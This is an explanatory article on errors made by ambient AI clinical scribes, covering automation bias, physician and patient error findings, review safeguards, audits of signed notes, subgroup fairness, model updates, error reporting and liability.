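Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI product had suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

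| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages don't carry over to scribes, because reading a mammogram is a different task from checking a note. But the radiologists had an easier job in one respect, because they had the mammogram in front of them, while a clinician reviewing a draft usually has only her memory of the visit to check it against.

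A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that clinicians pay less attention as scribes improve, and that a scribe that was wrong half the time "would keep you sharp". The radiologists kept following suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time, so frequent errors may not keep clinicians alert. But it is plausible that they pay less attention as scribes improve, and this could cancel out the benefit of a better product. Suppose an update reduces serious errors in drafts from 1% to 0.2%, and clinicians relax so much that they catch 50% of them instead of 90%. The share of signed notes with a serious error would be 0.1% both before and after the update.

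### Physicians who graded their own drafts

The best evidence on ordinary clinic notes comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of their own drafts with a short form, rating each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

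| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented text | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or credited to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some notes had more than one serious error (rated 4 or 5), so these errors came from 19 notes, or 5.3% (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 8.2%, treating the notes as independent). One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor hadn't proposed. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained such an error.

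The true rate could easily be higher, because nobody compared the drafts with recordings and the study counted only the errors that physicians noticed. Half of the assessments began more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. The physicians also had a form that prompted them to look for omissions and invented text, which they wouldn't have on a normal day. The pilot is good evidence that clinicians can find serious errors in drafts, but it can't show what share of those errors they find.

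### Errors that patients found

Patients have found errors that clinicians had already missed. The Next Web, following a report in the Guardian, describes several cases that Healthwatch England collected:

| What really happened | What the note or letter said | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| A test result read "null demyelination" | The patient had demyelination | Lost word |
| A consultant told a patient to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | Nothing about it | Omission |
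| A doctor neither prescribed nor discussed Prozac | The patient should continue taking Prozac | Invented text, or a misheard word |

Demyelination is the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis, so because one word was missing, a patient was told they might have a serious disease. The recogniser may have dropped "null", or the language model may have left it out of a correct transcript. The Next Web says that none of the errors involved a hallucinated fact, but the Prozac case looks very much like a hallucination.

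In another case reported by Healthwatch, a summary gave a patient the wrong diagnosis. The patient noticed because they worked in health care. Most patients would have had more trouble recognising the error. The service eventually corrected the record but described the mistake as a typo.

These cases show that serious errors get past clinicians in the NHS, but not how often. Healthwatch's 44 stories came from people who chose to send them, and people are more likely to write in when something has gone wrong. The count also leaves out patients who never read their notes, or who read them and believed them. One person wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make records better or worse overall.

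### Making errors easier to spot

The simplest safeguard is for clinicians to review the draft before the next patient comes in, while they still remember the conversation. This is usually possible, since *For the record* reports a wait of about a minute for a first draft after a 15-minute visit, but it requires gaps in the timetable. Taylor and colleagues recorded the delay before each assessment but didn't report whether physicians who waited longer found fewer errors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

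Many services also require clinicians to attest that they have reviewed each note. CHAI wants the software to block every unsigned note from entering the record, and wants hospitals to confirm this from its settings and logs. But a log can show only that someone clicked a button. The physicians in Biro's study had to send each reply themselves, and they still sent most of the errors. A more useful log would also record how long the draft was open, because a clinician who signs a 600-word note after five seconds can't have read it all.

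Some scribes link each statement in the note to the words it came from. Listening to five ten-second clips takes less than a minute, far less than replaying the whole consultation. The links should lead to the audio and not just the transcript. They can't reveal omissions, because an omission has no statement to click on, but a scribe could also list any symptoms, drugs and instructions in the transcript that it left out of the note. None of the studies of reviewers described above compared people with and without such links, so the case for the links rests mainly on common sense.

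Highlighting directs the clinician's attention to drugs, doses, allergies and negations. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) advises clinicians to check medicines, missing psychosocial details and additions that sound plausible. The plausible additions matter most, because absurd errors are easy to see without help. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an absurd error in a Dutch draft, where the heart drug nebivolol became "patient reports no fun".

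The software should highlight every drug name, not just those with low confidence scores, because a recogniser can get a name such as "clonazepam" wrong and still give it a high score. Missing words are harder to catch, because an omitted "null" leaves nothing to highlight. For test results, the software could compare the note with the original report. For allergies, it could show "allergies: not recorded" instead of a blank. Highlighting might also do harm if clinicians stop reading the rest of the note, so a hospital should test for this before relying on it.

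Clinicians can also ask the patient to check the draft by reading its key lines aloud. If the patient had heard "It says here that you should carry on with Prozac", they would probably have corrected it quickly. Some of the 30 clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* already sum up the visit aloud at the end to give the scribe a clear version to work from, but the interviews didn't measure whether this reduced errors. Reading back the draft also tests what the scribe wrote. The clinician should use ordinary words, since the researchers warn that speaking in medical jargon for the scribe's benefit could confuse patients.

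Patients who can read their notes can also catch errors, as some did in the Healthwatch cases, but only if they look and know enough to recognise a mistake. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people in Healthwatch's poll who had had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used. Some of their clinicians won't have used one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check the note. Healthwatch wants services to tell patients about scribes when they book and give them someone to contact about errors.

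In Healthcare Today, Cooper, the clinical director at Heidi, prefers training as the remedy. Stoiacovici and colleagues also call checking a trainable skill, but they ran a survey, not a trial of training. A hospital could test training cheaply by giving clinicians practice drafts with planted errors, like those Biro's team used, before and after a course. If clinicians catch few additional errors after the course, the money would be better spent on longer appointments or better software.

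### Auditing signed notes

A hospital can measure how well review works by comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits. The clinician caught any draft error that no longer appears in the signed note and missed any that remains.

Suppose auditors find 20 serious errors in the drafts, 14 of which the clinicians had corrected. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the hospital's clinicians don't catch 99% of errors. The auditors should also look for errors that clinicians added while editing.

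The audit has to happen before the vendor deletes the audio. CHAI notes that some vendors delete recordings immediately and others keep them for about 90 days, while transcripts may last from seven days to forever. A hospital should agree a retention period for its audit sample in the contract, and make sure the system saves the original draft as well as the signed version.

Regular audits can also show that a product is getting worse. If 1% of signed notes normally contain a serious error, a sample of 300 each quarter will contain about three such notes. A hospital could investigate whenever it finds seven or more. This threshold would cause a false alarm in about 3% of quarters and detect a rise in the error rate to 3% about 80% of the time. Smaller rises would often go unnoticed.

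Software could check every note instead of a sample. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. The test covered only statements that were in the summaries, and Fox and colleagues found in their other study that automated judges often miss omissions. Automated checks can help auditors choose which notes to review, but auditors still need a random sample to find errors the software misses.

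### What edit tracking can't show

Edit tracking measures how much clinicians change the drafts. It is popular because it costs almost nothing and needs no audio. In the Davis pilot, the supplier had figures for 960 notes. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

An unedited note may still have had a careful review, since the Davis physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed. A physician could also change fifty words to fix a clumsy paragraph and miss a serious error that takes one word to correct, such as a missing "no" before "allergies".

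Clinicians also edit for reasons other than accuracy. Of the 30 clinicians in the interview study, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or easier to review. One had learned to replace "it's not lupus" with "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection.

What clinicians change is more informative than how much they change. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits made by 73 clinicians. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medicines in 27.3%. In one example, a clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from "Keppra one pump" twice a day to "Keppra 500 mg". A sudden increase in corrections to drug names would be a useful warning for a hospital.

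But the researchers chose notes that clinicians had edited, and a record of edits can't include errors that everyone missed. If clinicians edit less over time, either the drafts have improved or the clinicians have stopped reading them closely. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes for signs of declining vigilance. The hospital would still need its audit to tell which explanation was right.

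### Patient groups and model updates

Hospitals should also break down their audit results by patient group. CHAI suggests acting if the word error rates of two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points. It also suggests that accuracy for the worst-served group should be at least 90% of that for the best-served group.

Both limits are too loose to rely on alone. If the error rate is 5% for most patients and 14% for people with a particular accent, the difference is nine points and the accuracy ratio is 0.905 (86% divided by 95%). The scribe passes both tests even though its error rate is nearly three times as high for one group. CHAI also recommends a review when one group's rate is "materially higher", which should catch this case if someone defines "materially". A hospital should also count serious errors by group and audit extra notes from small groups.

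Suppliers can also change a scribe's model after the hospital has tested it. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest re-evaluating scribes periodically as models change. A hospital could run a fixed set of recordings through the scribe before each update and compare the old and new notes. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the hospital can rerun a few recordings every week and look into any change larger than the usual variation between runs. The fixed set will miss problems with drugs or voices that it doesn't include, so the hospital also has to keep auditing real visits.

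Few hospitals could do all this for every group of patients. In their 2026 paper, Koenecke and colleagues propose audits modelled on the monitoring of medical devices after sale, with three parts:

- collecting medical speech from a realistic range of patients and clinicians
- measuring more than word error rate
- studying what patients and clinicians need from a scribe

A shared audit of this kind could include enough people with aphasia or a rare accent to give a meaningful result, which one hospital's sample rarely can. The proposal does not include a trial, so it is unclear how many errors such audits would prevent. The recordings would also need funding, ideally not from the suppliers alone.

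### Reporting errors

When clinicians correct an AI scribe's errors, most of the information about those errors is lost. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* criticises the lack of a consistent "flag this error" button in scribes, which suppliers could easily add. A good button would save the draft, the transcript, the software version and a short audio clip, and prompt the clinician to record whether the error had reached the signed note.

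These reports are useful for finding new types of error but can't show how often errors occur. Physicians in the Davis pilot completed only 356 of about 620 requested assessments, even though the form took a median of 38 seconds and they received reminders. If a hospital receives fewer reports this year, the scribe may have improved, or doctors may be more tired and reporting fewer of its errors.

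CHAI recommends a safety review and an investigation of the cause whenever a signed note contains an error that could cause moderate or severe harm. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro raise the possibility of mandatory incident reporting for generative AI in medicine.

### Who is responsible for a signed error?

Clinicians are usually expected to catch transcription errors. The cardiology team that saw "nebivolol" transcribed as "no fun" writes that "the clinician remains fully responsible for what is signed." There are decent reasons for this. The clinician was in the room and knows best what the note should say. Later readers can see from her signature that a qualified person has taken responsibility for the note. Doctors have long answered for letters that secretaries typed. A doctor who wasn't responsible for the note would also have less reason to read it.

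The main argument against leaving all the responsibility with the clinician is that people can't reliably do the checking that a signature implies. Most of Biro's physicians missed planted errors, and the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Suppliers and hospitals, rather than clinicians, choose the recogniser, set the length of appointments and decide when to delete the audio. If errors have no consequences for them, they have less reason to prevent them. Healthwatch wants clear roles and liability for manufacturers, health services, professionals and regulators. The UK's National Commission on AI in healthcare has also called for contracts that share responsibility.

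Clinicians who expect to carry all the liability may also add cautious phrases to the notes to protect themselves, as in the lupus example, making the notes longer and less useful.

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, so it may have to pay even when the doctor made the mistake. Whether it can recover money from the system's supplier depends largely on their contract. The doctor may separately have to explain the mistake to a professional regulator.

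A fair division of blame would depend on who could have prevented the error. Suppose a signed note says clonazepam instead of clobazam. If the scribe highlighted the drug and the doctor had time to check it but clicked past it, the doctor should take most of the blame. If the hospital booked patients so tightly that nobody could read the drafts, the hospital should take most of it. If the supplier replaced the recogniser without telling anyone, and the new version started getting clobazam wrong, the supplier should take much of the blame.

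Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the evidence still exists. CHAI recommends keeping a tamper-evident record for each visit, including the software version, its safety settings and proof of the clinician's review. One reason it gives is legal defence, since lawsuits over scribes are under way and insurers are narrowing their cover for AI. The same record could protect a doctor who checked the note, by showing that she opened the link to the audio and that the clip was too unclear for anyone to tell which drug the patient had named.
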